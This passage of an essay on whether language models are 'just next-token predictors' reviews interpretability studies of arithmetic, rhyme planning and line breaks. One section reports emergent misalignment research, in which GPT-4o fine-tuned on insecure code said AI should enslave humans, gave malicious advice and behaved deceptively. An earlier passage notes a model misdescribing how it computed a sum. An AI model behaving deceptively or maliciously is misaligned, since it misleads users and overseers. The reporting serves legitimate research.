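Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by interfering with the model. When they removed any one of the five circles from its output, the loss rose substantially. When they removed everything except the five circles, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been noise. Replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values from their trigonometric formulas raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. When they blocked the ten directions in the activations that carry the cosines and sines, the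 loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that a model would get by guessing at random among the 113 answers.

Circles do not appear in the recipe. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes the same method in a different kind of network, an image generator that learned modular addition with pictures in place of numbers. The generator also combines periodic features through trigonometric identities.

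### The same task with a different algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that training does not always produce this method when the task is modular addition. They trained two small transformers to add modulo 59, one with normal attention and one with attention fixed so that both numbers always counted equally. Both models placed the numbers on circles and got every answer right, but only the model with normal attention used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues named the clock algorithm.

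The model with fixed attention used an algorithm called the pizza algorithm. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, where a pizza's toppings would be. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 12 and 1, 10 and 3, and 8 and 5 all add up to 1 modulo 12. Their midpoints are at different distances from the center but lie on one straight line through it. Every other sum has its own line. The model can therefore find the answer by checking which line the midpoint is closest to, or equivalently, which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

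The clock algorithm has to multiply numbers from one input by numbers from the other, which attention can do because it multiplies activations by activations. The pizza algorithm needs only averages and absolute values, and ReLU computes the absolute values as it does in the exclusive-or network. To get from the midpoint's direction to the answer, the model has to double an angle. It does this approximately, using |cos t| − |sin t|, which is close to cos 2t.

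The pizza algorithm has trouble adding numbers that are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is the center whatever their sum. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close, and their midpoints are so near the center that small errors can push them into the wrong slice.

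Zhong and colleagues used this to tell the algorithms apart, testing each model with only one circle at a time. The accuracy of the model with fixed attention dropped to zero for pairs at certain distances from each other, as the pizza algorithm predicts, while distance made no difference to the other model. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the first model's single-circle scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The complete model uses several circles, which compensate for each other's weaknesses. One circle alone gave 33% accuracy, and three gave 91%.

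Zhong and colleagues trained many more models with attention somewhere between fixed and normal. Models with strong attention tended to learn the clock algorithm and those with weak attention the pizza algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. So the architecture influences which algorithm training finds, but the researchers learned this by looking inside the trained models. Most models learned neither algorithm. Among the one-layer models with perfect accuracy, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles, and among models with two to four layers the figure was between 6% and 12%. Others placed the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left most of those algorithms for later work.

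Clocks and pizzas both use circles, and whether they count as one algorithm or two depends on how abstractly one describes them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a scheme that treats them as variants of one algorithm. But the two differ in which pairs of numbers are hard for a model, and nobody could see that difference in the list of operations or in the models' perfect test results.

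### How language models add

GPT-J, a language model from 2021 with 6 billion weights, gets about one in five two-digit additions wrong. The computer performs billions of multiplications, with practically no errors, to produce each wrong answer. Those multiplications are separate from the addition the model is attempting, and the documentation doesn't describe how the model adds.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three language models of similar size, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, add numbers. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent a number as a point on a helix, a curve like a coiled spring. Their activations contain a straight line that tracks the number's size and four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle with a period of 10 tracks the last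 digit. For 36 + 59, six tenths of a turn followed by nine tenths ends halfway around the circle, at 5. The circle with a period of 2 gives an odd result.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum and swapped in activations for a different first number. The real activations for that number raised the score of the new correct answer by 8.3. Values from their helix formula alone raised it by 7.2, so the helix carries most of the information the model needs. A formula of similar size without circles raised it by only 3.1. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the equals sign, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

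This looks like the clock algorithm, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not work out how layers 14 to 18 perform its central step, combining two helices into one. They suspect that these layers use trigonometric identities. They also found weaker evidence of the algorithm in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and think that this model probably uses additional methods.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a different conclusion a few months earlier in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, a study of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama3 models. They argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each apply a simple rule, rather than memorized answers or a proper algorithm. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B becomes active because the result, 158, is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to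 other patterns, such as an even first number. Each rule raises the correct answer's score a little, and together the rules usually give it the highest score.

Nikankin and colleagues identified the 3,200 most important neurons for each of the four basic operations and could assign 91% of them to a type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, the model's accuracy on problems where that rule applies fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. This is good evidence that the rules matter. But the researchers defined the types themselves, and they counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap was above 60%, so some of these neurons may be doing something else.

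The two accounts may be closer than they sound. A neuron that responds to even numbers is both applying a rule and reading the circle with a period of 2. The dispute is about whether the pieces form one procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark would need to find the missing step to show that they do, while Nikankin and colleagues would need to show that no such step exists, which is harder. Both teams worked with models that treat a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that reads numbers digit by digit must do something at least partly different.

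In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds two numbers, and found a method with elements of both accounts. The model uses parallel paths, one of which estimates the rough size of the sum while another determines its last digit. A blog review of the paper compares some of the model's features to entries in a lookup table. One becomes active when the inputs end in 6 and 9, and favors answers that end in 5.

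Gyges recounts that when someone asks the model how it got the result, its answer describes carrying digits in the normal way. People explain addition this way in the texts the model learned from, so the answer is a good prediction of text even though it misdescribes the calculation. Asking the model therefore can't replace examining its internal computation.

### A trace and an explanation

Anyone with the weights can follow the calculation from the first number to the last, so a defender of the reductive rebuttal can reply that there is no mystery. At one multiplication per second, a person would need about 5,500 years to do GPT-3's calculation for one token, but a computer can do it in a moment and save every intermediate result. The saved trace leaves out nothing that the model did, and every number in it follows from the ones before.

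But the researchers in all of these studies had complete traces from the start. Nanda and colleagues could look up any activation for any of the 12,769 pairs, but they could not yet explain why the numbers came out as they did. Gyges describes the same problem in a large model that writes a poem. Each word depends on every word of the request, the poem so far, chance and billions of weights. A computer can track all of this, but a summary tends to be either uninformative or still too much for a person to take in.

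An explanation is much shorter than a trace, and it applies to cases that nobody has traced. Three trigonometric identities cover every pair of numbers modulo 113. We can predict from the pizza algorithm which pairs a model with only one circle will handle poorly. The clock algorithm implies that deleting circle 14 will worsen the model's performance but deleting circle 15 will not, and Nanda and colleagues confirmed such predictions for every circle.

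Explanations also help us understand a model's mistakes. When GPT-J gets an addition problem wrong, its answer is 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. The helix suggests a better explanation than forgetting to carry, which is probably what a person who made such errors would have done. The strongest pattern in the model's final scores repeats every 10 numbers, so when the correct answer is 95, the scores for 85 and 105 are high as well. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the carrying explanation and found that errors of −10 were no more common in sums that require carrying. A trace of a single wrong answer would have shown the high score for 85, but not the general tendency to give high scores to numbers 10 away from the correct answer.

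The explanation of modular addition also changed how researchers see the training process. Judging by its answers alone, the model seems to learn addition suddenly after about 10,000 passes. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which circles to look for, they measured them in earlier versions of the model and found that the circles had been growing since about pass 1,400, while the model still relied on memorized answers. The late jump happened as training cleared those answers away, though the researchers still could not predict when it would come. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the same account to predict that a network without the freedom to memorize would learn without the long delay.

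Someone who has only the weights could also answer many of these questions by experiment, running the model on new inputs or deleting parts of it. With 12,769 possible inputs, one can try them all. A language model with GPT-3's vocabulary has about 10 to the power of 47 possible prompts of ten tokens, so testing can cover only a tiny sample. Drawing conclusions about the rest requires a reason to think that they resemble the sample, and the trace doesn't provide one.

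The clock algorithm follows from the weights and adds no new fact about what the model computes. In that sense, the defender could rightly say that an explanation only rearranges what the weights already contain. But people don't know everything that follows from what they know, so someone can know every weight without knowing the algorithm. Similarly, anyone who has learned the rules of chess has all the information needed to work out the result of perfect play, but nobody knows what that result is.

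Modular *multiplication* is an even closer example. Small transformers learn it as readily as addition, but for years their method seemed less interpretable. When researchers searched the weights for circles, as they had done for addition, they found every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they were looking for the wrong circles. Modulo a prime such as 7, every number except zero is a power of a suitable base. With base 3, for example, 2 is 3 to the power of 2, and 6 is 3 to the power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents and gets 3 to the power of 5, which is 5 modulo 7. This is correct, because 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The numbers fall onto a few clean circles when they are arranged by exponent instead of by size, and the model turns out to multiply by adding exponents, as a slide rule does.

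Before June 2026, a person with the weights of such a model could follow every multiplication, but people did not know how the calculation worked. They know now, although the calculation is the same. The second premise of the reductive rebuttal, that whoever knows the operations and the objective knows how the system works, is therefore false even when the network has one small task and the person also knows the weights.

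The trace may still be the best anyone can get in some cases. Gyges suspects that the better a system uses its size, the less anyone can shorten the description of what it does, until the only correct explanation is the whole system. Some of a large model's skills could be like this, with thousands of special cases and no common principle. The multiplication models also looked like this until someone arranged the numbers differently, which is a reason to be careful with this conclusion. But if Gyges is right about some skill, a person with the full trace would have nothing left to discover about it and would still have to run the model to find out what it does next.

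## Does knowing the training objective reveal what was learned?

The phrase "next-token predictor" can describe a language model's output format, its training objective or its internal procedure. The format is a list of probabilities, one for every token that could come next. The objective is to give a high probability to the token that did come next in the training text. The procedure is how the trained model computes those probabilities from the text. Developers choose the format and the objective but not the procedure, so "just next-token prediction" explains the procedure only if it can be inferred from the format or the objective.

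### Any writer fits the format

The format gives nothing away, because one can describe every source of text in the same way. This follows from the chain rule of probability. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given that the first has happened. Applying this twice gives the probability of a text that consists of the tokens a, b and c:

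P(a, b, c) = P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | a, b)

The vertical bar means "given". In a longer text, each further token adds one factor, its probability given all the tokens before it. A language model outputs these factors.

Suppose a man answers the question about the hot dog by deciding on a complete reply and then typing it. He types "Not today" 50% of the time, "Not ever" 20% and "Or fries" 30%. His first word is therefore "Not" 70% of the time and "Or" 30%. After "Not", the next word is "today" with probability 0.5 ÷ 0.7 = 5/7 and "ever" with probability 2/7. After "Or", it is always "fries". A program that draws one word at a time from these probabilities will type "Not today" with probability 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5, exactly as often as the man does.

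The man knew his last word before he typed the first, while the program could be a table with five entries, yet nobody could tell them apart by reading their replies. Even a pocket calculator can be described as outputting next-token probabilities, since it gives the correct next digit a probability of 1. A language model does output next-token probabilities, but this doesn't rule out planning, calculating or looking things up.

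Transformers perform a fixed amount of arithmetic per token, however hard the question is. People sometimes confuse this limit with the next-token format. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that a system with this limit can't be doing principled reasoning on its own, as Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) recount in *What's the plan?*. Their argument is about computing time, which the format doesn't restrict. Another machine with the same format could spend an hour on a difficult token, and a transformer can spread a calculation over many tokens by writing out the steps.

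### What a low loss guarantees

The objective is more informative. According to *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026), training nudges a model toward the correct next token tens of trillions of times. A model can reach the lowest possible loss only if its probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose that in texts with the hot dog question, the next token is "Or" 50% of the time, "Not" 30% of the time and "The" 20% of the time. The small model from the pocket-calculator example gave these tokens probabilities of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. Its average loss on such texts is 0.5 × 1.41 + 0.3 × 0.41 + 0.2 × 2.41, or about 1.31. A model with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would have an average loss of 1.03, the lowest possible. So if we know that a model's loss is close to the minimum, we know roughly what it will output on text like its training data.

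The loss depends only on the probabilities a network outputs. Two networks that output the same probabilities have the same loss, even if they add numbers with different algorithms, such as the ones known as Clock and Pizza. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, write that the training objective "tells us little about *how*" models perform their task. They collect evidence that very different mechanisms exist side by side. Models store some passages of their training text word for word. They also learn n-gram statistics, which are counts of how often a word follows a particular short sequence, such as "dog" after "The best pet is a". They also form features, which are patterns of activations that correspond to something a person can name. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and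 in pictures. Beckmann and Queloz use this evidence to argue that models have a kind of understanding, but one can reject that conclusion and still accept that the objective is compatible with all these mechanisms.

The loss also reveals little about unusual inputs. If some type of prompt accounts for one in a million training tokens, and the model has a loss of 10 on it instead of 2, its average loss rises by only 0.000008. Performance on prompts that never occur in training doesn't affect the average at all. What the model does on those prompts depends on how its learned algorithm extends to new cases. Gradient descent may well favor some extensions over others, but that preference is not part of the objective.

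### The comparison with evolution

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that training on next-token prediction shapes a model's internal workings, but those workings need not resemble next-token prediction. He compares training with evolution. Natural selection favored people who survived and reproduced, yet someone solving a math problem is thinking about the order of operations, not about having children. A monk can also choose celibacy, even though the brain he uses to make that choice evolved for reproduction.

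He admits that the comparison is "slightly off" because it mixes two levels. Evolution could not fit everything a person needs to know into the genome, so it produced brains that learn. According to predictive coding, an influential theory in neuroscience, brains learn largely by predicting their next sensory input. By this reasoning, next-token prediction corresponds to predicting sensory input, and evolution corresponds to the AI company, which designs models to make a profit. This version avoids mixing levels, but it relies on a theory of the brain that is still debated.

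The comparison with evolution is loose in other ways too. Natural selection keeps or discards whole organisms, and nobody wrote down a formula for fitness. Gradient descent uses an exact formula to calculate a slope for every weight, so it ties a network to its objective much more tightly. The monk also doesn't reproduce, whereas a base model given a strange prompt still outputs probabilities for the next token.

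Knowing what a process selects for does not, in general, reveal how its products work. Biologists knew that eyes helped animals survive, but they still had to dissect eyes to learn how they work. Researchers can only find out whether the training objective reveals how a language model works by examining the model's internals.

### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, also examined how it writes rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise, writing until it reached the end of the line and only then choosing a word that did both.

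Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network that imitates Haiku but replaces its neurons with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They labeled the features by looking at the texts that activate them. For the couplet, they then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to "rabbit" and how those features influenced one another.

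The graph did not match the researchers' expectation. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of that line by activating features that usually precede comparisons.

A graph of the substitute network is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing Haiku's activations. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to write a different line ending in "habit", such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also insert a word that didn't rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". When they switched on the "green" feature, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant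 green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word, "green" or "rabbit", in 70% of cases. In the couplet about the carrot, the intervention had an effect only at the line-break token.

Training can produce this kind of planning even though each loss measures the prediction of only one token. When the model computes the probabilities for "rabbit", its attention heads use activations from earlier positions, including the line break. The loss for "rabbit" therefore depends partly on what the model computed at the line break. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that this computation helps predict "rabbit" several tokens later, as well as the word immediately after the line break.

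Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either their method missed the features in the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan. They say their attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also say the published examples are successes, and that these capture a small fraction of what the model does.

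Maar and colleagues add that nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce the result, because Haiku's weights are secret. So they used a simpler method to test 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion weights. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they collected 105 opening lines. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines with one sound and subtracted the average for another sound. They then enlarged the difference slightly and added it to the activations at a single token of a new poem. Most of the models then rhymed with the new sound about as often as they normally rhymed with the original one. For example, Gemma 2 9B originally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the change toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

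The change also affects the middle of the second line. If it only gave the model wrong information about how the first line ended, and the model still looked for a rhyme at the last moment, we would expect the middle to stay the same. Maar and colleagues also took second lines that the models had written, removed the last word and the whole first line, and had the models complete them again. In every model, the new word rhymed with the missing first line more often than chance would explain, so the earlier words must have been leading up to a rhyme. A similar test used questions with one-word answers, where a planned "elephant" requires "an" instead of "a". The result clearly isn't peculiar to Claude, though Maar and colleagues' term for such planning, "universal", is strong for evidence from two tasks and four model families.

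### Where to break a line

Rhyming may be a special case because it forces a writer to look ahead. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how a model predicts line breaks, which sounds much more like plain next-token prediction. Many training texts, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines of limited width. A line break is a token, so a model has to predict where the breaks are to get a low loss on these texts.

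People can see when a line is full, but a model receives only token numbers, which don't show how many letters a word has. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a text whose lines have at most 50 characters. The last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 characters, so the correct next token is a line break. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would bring the line to only 46 characters, so the correct next token would be "tin".

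Researchers took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks and inserted new ones at widths between 15 and 150 characters. Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to every width and usually predicted the breaks correctly by the third line. To predict a break, it has to keep track of the current line's length, the maximum line length and the length of the next word.

The model represents the length of the current line as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions of its activations. It represents the permitted width on a similar curve. An attention head rotates one curve relative to the other so that its attention score is highest when the current length is slightly below the permitted width.

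It is easier to see why the curve has to bend if the lengths lie on a circle. Suppose that neighboring lengths are 2 degrees apart, which puts the limit of 50 at 100 degrees, and that the head rotates the current length by 10 degrees. A length of 45 characters then also lands at 100 degrees. The score is the cosine of the angle between the rotated length and the limit, which gives 1.00 for 45 characters, 0.99 for 42 and 0.64 for 20. If the lengths were plain numbers on a straight line and the score were their product, 42 characters would score 42 × 50 = 2,100 and 60 would score 60 × 50 = 3,000. The score would keep rising past the limit instead of peaking near it.

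The circle's scores for 42 and 45 are too close for this task. The extra dimensions make the real curve bend more sharply, and the model combines several heads that rotate by different amounts. It could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17 with only one head. Finally, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. It represents them in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text, and it scored a place with a line break higher than one without in 91% of pairs.

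They tested their account with several interventions. Deleting the six dimensions raised the loss substantially where the next token was a line break, but hardly anywhere else. At the end of the aluminum text, they replaced the activations for a length of 42 characters with average activations for other lengths, and the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly.

The researchers also built an optical illusion for the model. Some of the heads that locate the previous line break also respond to the string "@@", which marks positions in lists of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum text diverted these heads and disrupted the prediction, although the line's length stayed the same. The researchers tried 180 such character pairs. Most had only a moderate effect, and the few that badly disrupted the prediction mostly came from program code.

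This task was entirely next-token prediction, and the researchers knew the correct answer at every position. Yet their first explanation failed. They looked for a single number that grows with the length of the line. A formula of that kind predicts the length almost perfectly from the activations, but the model doesn't represent length that way. They also didn't think to separate the current line's length from the permitted width, and they didn't expect the model to store the width only at line breaks. They learned what to look for by examining the features.

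Gurnee and colleagues didn't study how the model works out the permitted width from earlier lines of different lengths, what it does when unsure of its count, or how it handles words made of several tokens. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports a similar representation of position in open models. It also warns that automatically generated labels for the features often miss what the features contribute to the counting.

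### Is a chatbot still a predictor?

The rhyming and line-breaking studies used a post-trained model, and people disagree about whether "next-token prediction" is the right name for what post-training teaches. Kelsey Piper argues in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are not simply next-token predictors. She installed the base version of GPT-2 and typed "who was the president in 1880". It continued the sentence with invented details about a president who resigned "under fire" instead of answering. She attributes almost all of the intelligent behavior of today's chatbots to post-training.

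Piper's experiment shows well what a base model does with a question, but it can't show how much post-training contributes, because GPT-2 is from 2019 and tiny by current standards. Piper partly acknowledges this by calling the model very weak. Comparing a recent base model with its own post-trained version would be fairer.

A reader commented below the article that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage. The reader argued that fine-tuning shifts the distribution of predictions and that almost all of the information is already in the base model. Gyges agrees that the models are "glorified autocomplete", even after post-training, when a chatbot "only autocompletes stuff a chatbot would say".

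Garrin McGoldrick illustrates the opposite view with two chess programs in a September 2026 blog post, which Downes (2026) discusses in *"Next-token predictor" is the wrong mental model for LLMs*. One program returns the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other returns the move with the best chance of winning, and it has also learned from games it played itself. McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second program a next-move predictor, although both receive a position and return a move. Downes finds this convincing.

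Training the small model to predict the texts about the hot dog pushes the probability of "Not" toward 0.3, because "Not" comes next in 30% of them. If a checker then gives one point to replies that begin with "Not" and none to the others, the average score equals the probability of "Not", so reinforcement learning pushes that probability toward 1. That probability no longer estimates how often "Not" follows the question in any existing text.

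The two methods use similar arithmetic, though. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the program draws a token and adjusts the weights as if that token had been the correct one, but multiplies the adjustment by the score. If "Not" scores one point, the step is identical to a step of ordinary training on a text in which "Not" came next. People who speak of a shifted distribution are therefore right about the mechanics. Gyges goes too far in saying that the objective always concerns the statistics of the input data. That is true of fine-tuning on example answers, but when a model generates its own answers and a program checks them, no text contains the correct next token.

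Most of this dispute is about which meaning of the phrase to use.

| Who | Claim about a chatbot | Meaning of "next-token predictor" |
|---|---|---|
| Piper | It is not simply a next-token predictor | Mostly the objective |
| McGoldrick | "Predictor" gives the wrong picture | The objective |
| Piper's critic | It is a next-token predictor at every stage | The format |
| Gyges | It autocompletes what a chatbot would say | The objective, including post-training |
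| Alexander | Its inside doesn't look like prediction | The procedure |

Piper also argues that a chatbot can write deliberately surprising text on request, and that a machine that only produces likely words could not. This is evidence against the idea that a model always writes what is common on the internet. But it is consistent with next-token prediction, because the request is part of the text the model is continuing, and surprising words are likely to follow such a request.

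"Next-token prediction" leaves out part of the objective, as Piper and McGoldrick argue, though the format stays the same, as their critics say. Neither fact shows what procedure the model learned. Gyges, who defends the word "autocomplete" more firmly than anyone else here, also says that people do not understand the result of training "in any deep way". He compares this to knowing that rivers are just water, which gives him almost no information about any given river.

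### When a model learned more than its lesson

A defender of the reductive rebuttal can accept all this and list every objective, including those of post-training. A series of fine-tuning experiments tests how much such a list reveals about what a model learned. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on answers to programming requests. The code in these answers had security holes that the answers didn't mention. The objective was the usual one, to make the example answers more probable.

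The fine-tuned GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, but its behavior outside programming also changed. It said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behavior the developers didn't intend. According to a Japanese-language summary by Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

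Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that users had requested for a security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that neither dataset had the same effect. So the insecure code alone is not enough to explain the change, which also depends on whether the conversation gives an innocent reason for the code.

The training set contained programming tasks but no questions about the future of humanity. The loss therefore measured only how well the model reproduced the code, and two models that answered those questions very differently could have had the same loss. The problem is the same as with unfamiliar inputs, except that the original GPT-4o had answered these questions harmlessly and the new data contained no instruction to change that.

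Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call the result an "unexpected phenomenon" in the *Nature* version of their paper. *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, their account of the discovery, describes how they found it while working on another paper, about whether a model trained to write insecure code can tell that it does so.

There is some evidence that other experts would not have expected it either. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post, reports a pre-registered survey in which AI safety experts failed to predict that training on narrow harmful tasks would cause broader misalignment. The post is a secondhand source and places the survey before the experiments, which is hard to reconcile with an accidental discovery. The survey more likely came after the discovery and before publication. Some safety researchers can fairly say that they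 always expected training to generalize in strange ways, but that expectation is much less specific than a prediction that training on insecure code would lead a model to praise enslaving humans.

The size of the effect is also disputed. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post about another follow-up study, objects that the large figures depend on hand-picked questions or on test formats that resemble the training data. In the cleanest test with an open model, Qwen2.5, the rate was only around 5%. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* points out that some of the bad answers look like ordinary overfitting, in which a model brings up its training topic where it doesn't belong. For example, a model trained to give risky financial advice may give more of it when asked "What is your wish?" These objections weaken the more dramatic descriptions of the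 effect, but even 5% is a lot for a kind of answer that the training data never included.

Owain Evans (2025), who led the research, suggested in a talk that the effect occurs because the training rewards malicious behavior in code and does nothing to keep the model well-behaved elsewhere. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. That doesn't fit well with the finding that training on secure code was harmless, or with Evans's report that the effect also appears in models not yet trained on human preferences. Another explanation is that the model adopts a general character that would naturally write insecure code. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's interview with Evans, when OpenAI repeated the experiment, the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to take on a "bad boy persona".

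The same interview describes an experiment with even more harmless data. Evans's team trained a model on 90 facts about a person, such as his favorite soup and composer. None of the facts was political, but together they matched Adolf Hitler, and after training the model began to identify as him. Someone could have known the exact training objective, read the whole data set, and approved both.

The defender's one good remaining reply is that the researchers didn't know everything about how the model was trained. They knew all the details of the fine-tuning, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's original training data, from which the model must have learned its idea of a malicious character. Someone with complete information might have foreseen the result, but so far nobody has predicted such a result in advance.

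The objective may still explain a good part of the effect. Intelligibberish reports later research in which a model that had become harmful in general reached a lower loss on the training data, and withstood disturbances better, than one that was harmful only in the narrow task. If so, gradient descent produced a generally harmful model because that was the better solution to the problem the researchers had set. Although they had set the problem themselves, they had to train both kinds of model and compare them to find out which solution was better.

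## Is a model opaque in the way a brain is?

People often answer the reductive rebuttal by comparing a language model with a brain. The comparison is an argument in three steps:

1. A brain consists of neurons, and neurons obey the laws of physics and chemistry.
2. Someone can know this without knowing how a brain remembers a name or forms a sentence.
3. Therefore, someone can know what a system's parts do without knowing how the system works, and this may be true of a language model too.

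The brain is a counterexample to the claim that knowing a system's basic operations is enough to know how it works. But this counterexample can't show that any particular model is opaque, because a pocket calculator also consists of parts that obey physics, and people understand calculators very well.

A defender of the rebuttal can reasonably reply that people may fail to understand brains only because they lack data, since nobody has recorded every neuron in a human brain or measured every connection. No such data are missing for a language model. The comparison therefore needs a system that people fail to understand even when they have the low-level facts.

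### Known laws, unexplained metals

Some metals lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough, which physicists call superconductivity. *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) says that physicists took 30 years to explain it after they had every fundamental law they needed.

The physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but he denied that people can therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the universe, an idea he called the "constructionist" hypothesis. He wrote that "psychology is not applied biology, nor is biology applied chemistry." In his view, large collections of particles have new properties at each level of complexity, and understanding them takes new concepts and as much creativity as finding the laws did.

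One of Anderson's examples is ammonia, a molecule with one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms. Chemists describe it as a pyramid. The nitrogen slips through the triangle of hydrogens about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out. But any state of the molecule that doesn't change over time is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its mirror image, so it isn't shaped like a pyramid. Anderson challenged his readers to predict the flipping from quantum mechanics without using the pyramid at any stage. The circles play a similar role in explaining the modular addition model.

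However, physicists could not calculate superconductivity directly from the laws of physics because the equations involve far too many particles, whereas a computer carries out the whole calculation for a language model every time the model runs. A defender could say that Anderson's physicists lacked computing power and that nobody has this problem with a model. Anderson also thought there might be no useful parallel between his simplest cases and truly complex biological or cultural ones.

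### A peg and two holes

In *Philosophy and our mental life*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) used an example in which calculation is not the obstacle. Sober (1999) retells it in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*. A board has a square hole 1 inch wide and a round hole 1 inch in diameter. A cubical peg measuring 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one.

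The explanation is geometrical. The peg's side is shorter than 1 inch, so it fits the square hole. Its diagonal is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, which is too long for the round hole. The same explanation holds for wood, steel or any other rigid material.

Suppose someone calculates the movements of every molecule in the peg and the board, and correctly predicts that the peg will pass through one hole and get stuck at the other. Putnam asked why anyone would call this an explanation. He complained that the lower-level account "conceals those laws" that the geometrical account brings out (quoted in Murphy's 2025 blog essay, *Functionalism vs Materialism*). The same complaint applies to a complete trace of a language model's calculation.

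Sober disagrees with Putnam. He argues that explanations come in different levels of detail, and that one with more detail than we want still explains the event. It would be wrong to say that the peg fits because it is green, since its color has no effect, but the molecules do have an effect. Scientists who want to know why smoking causes cancer seek a lower-level account when they look for the ingredients of smoke that do the damage. Putnam was also less strict than he sounds. Sober reports that Putnam didn't mind whether people called the molecular story a non-explanation or just a "terrible" explanation, as long as they accepted that a more general explanation is better.

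Sober's objection is convincing, but it gives little support to the reductive rebuttal. The account he defends includes the position of every molecule, while "It's just matrix multiplication" includes none of the weights. It is more like saying that the peg is just wood, which doesn't tell anyone whether it will fit. Similarly, people knew that smoke consists of chemicals, but scientists still had to find out which ones cause cancer.

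### Brain research on a video game chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether complete data lead to understanding. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Engineers had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches). A simulation based on this map computes the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

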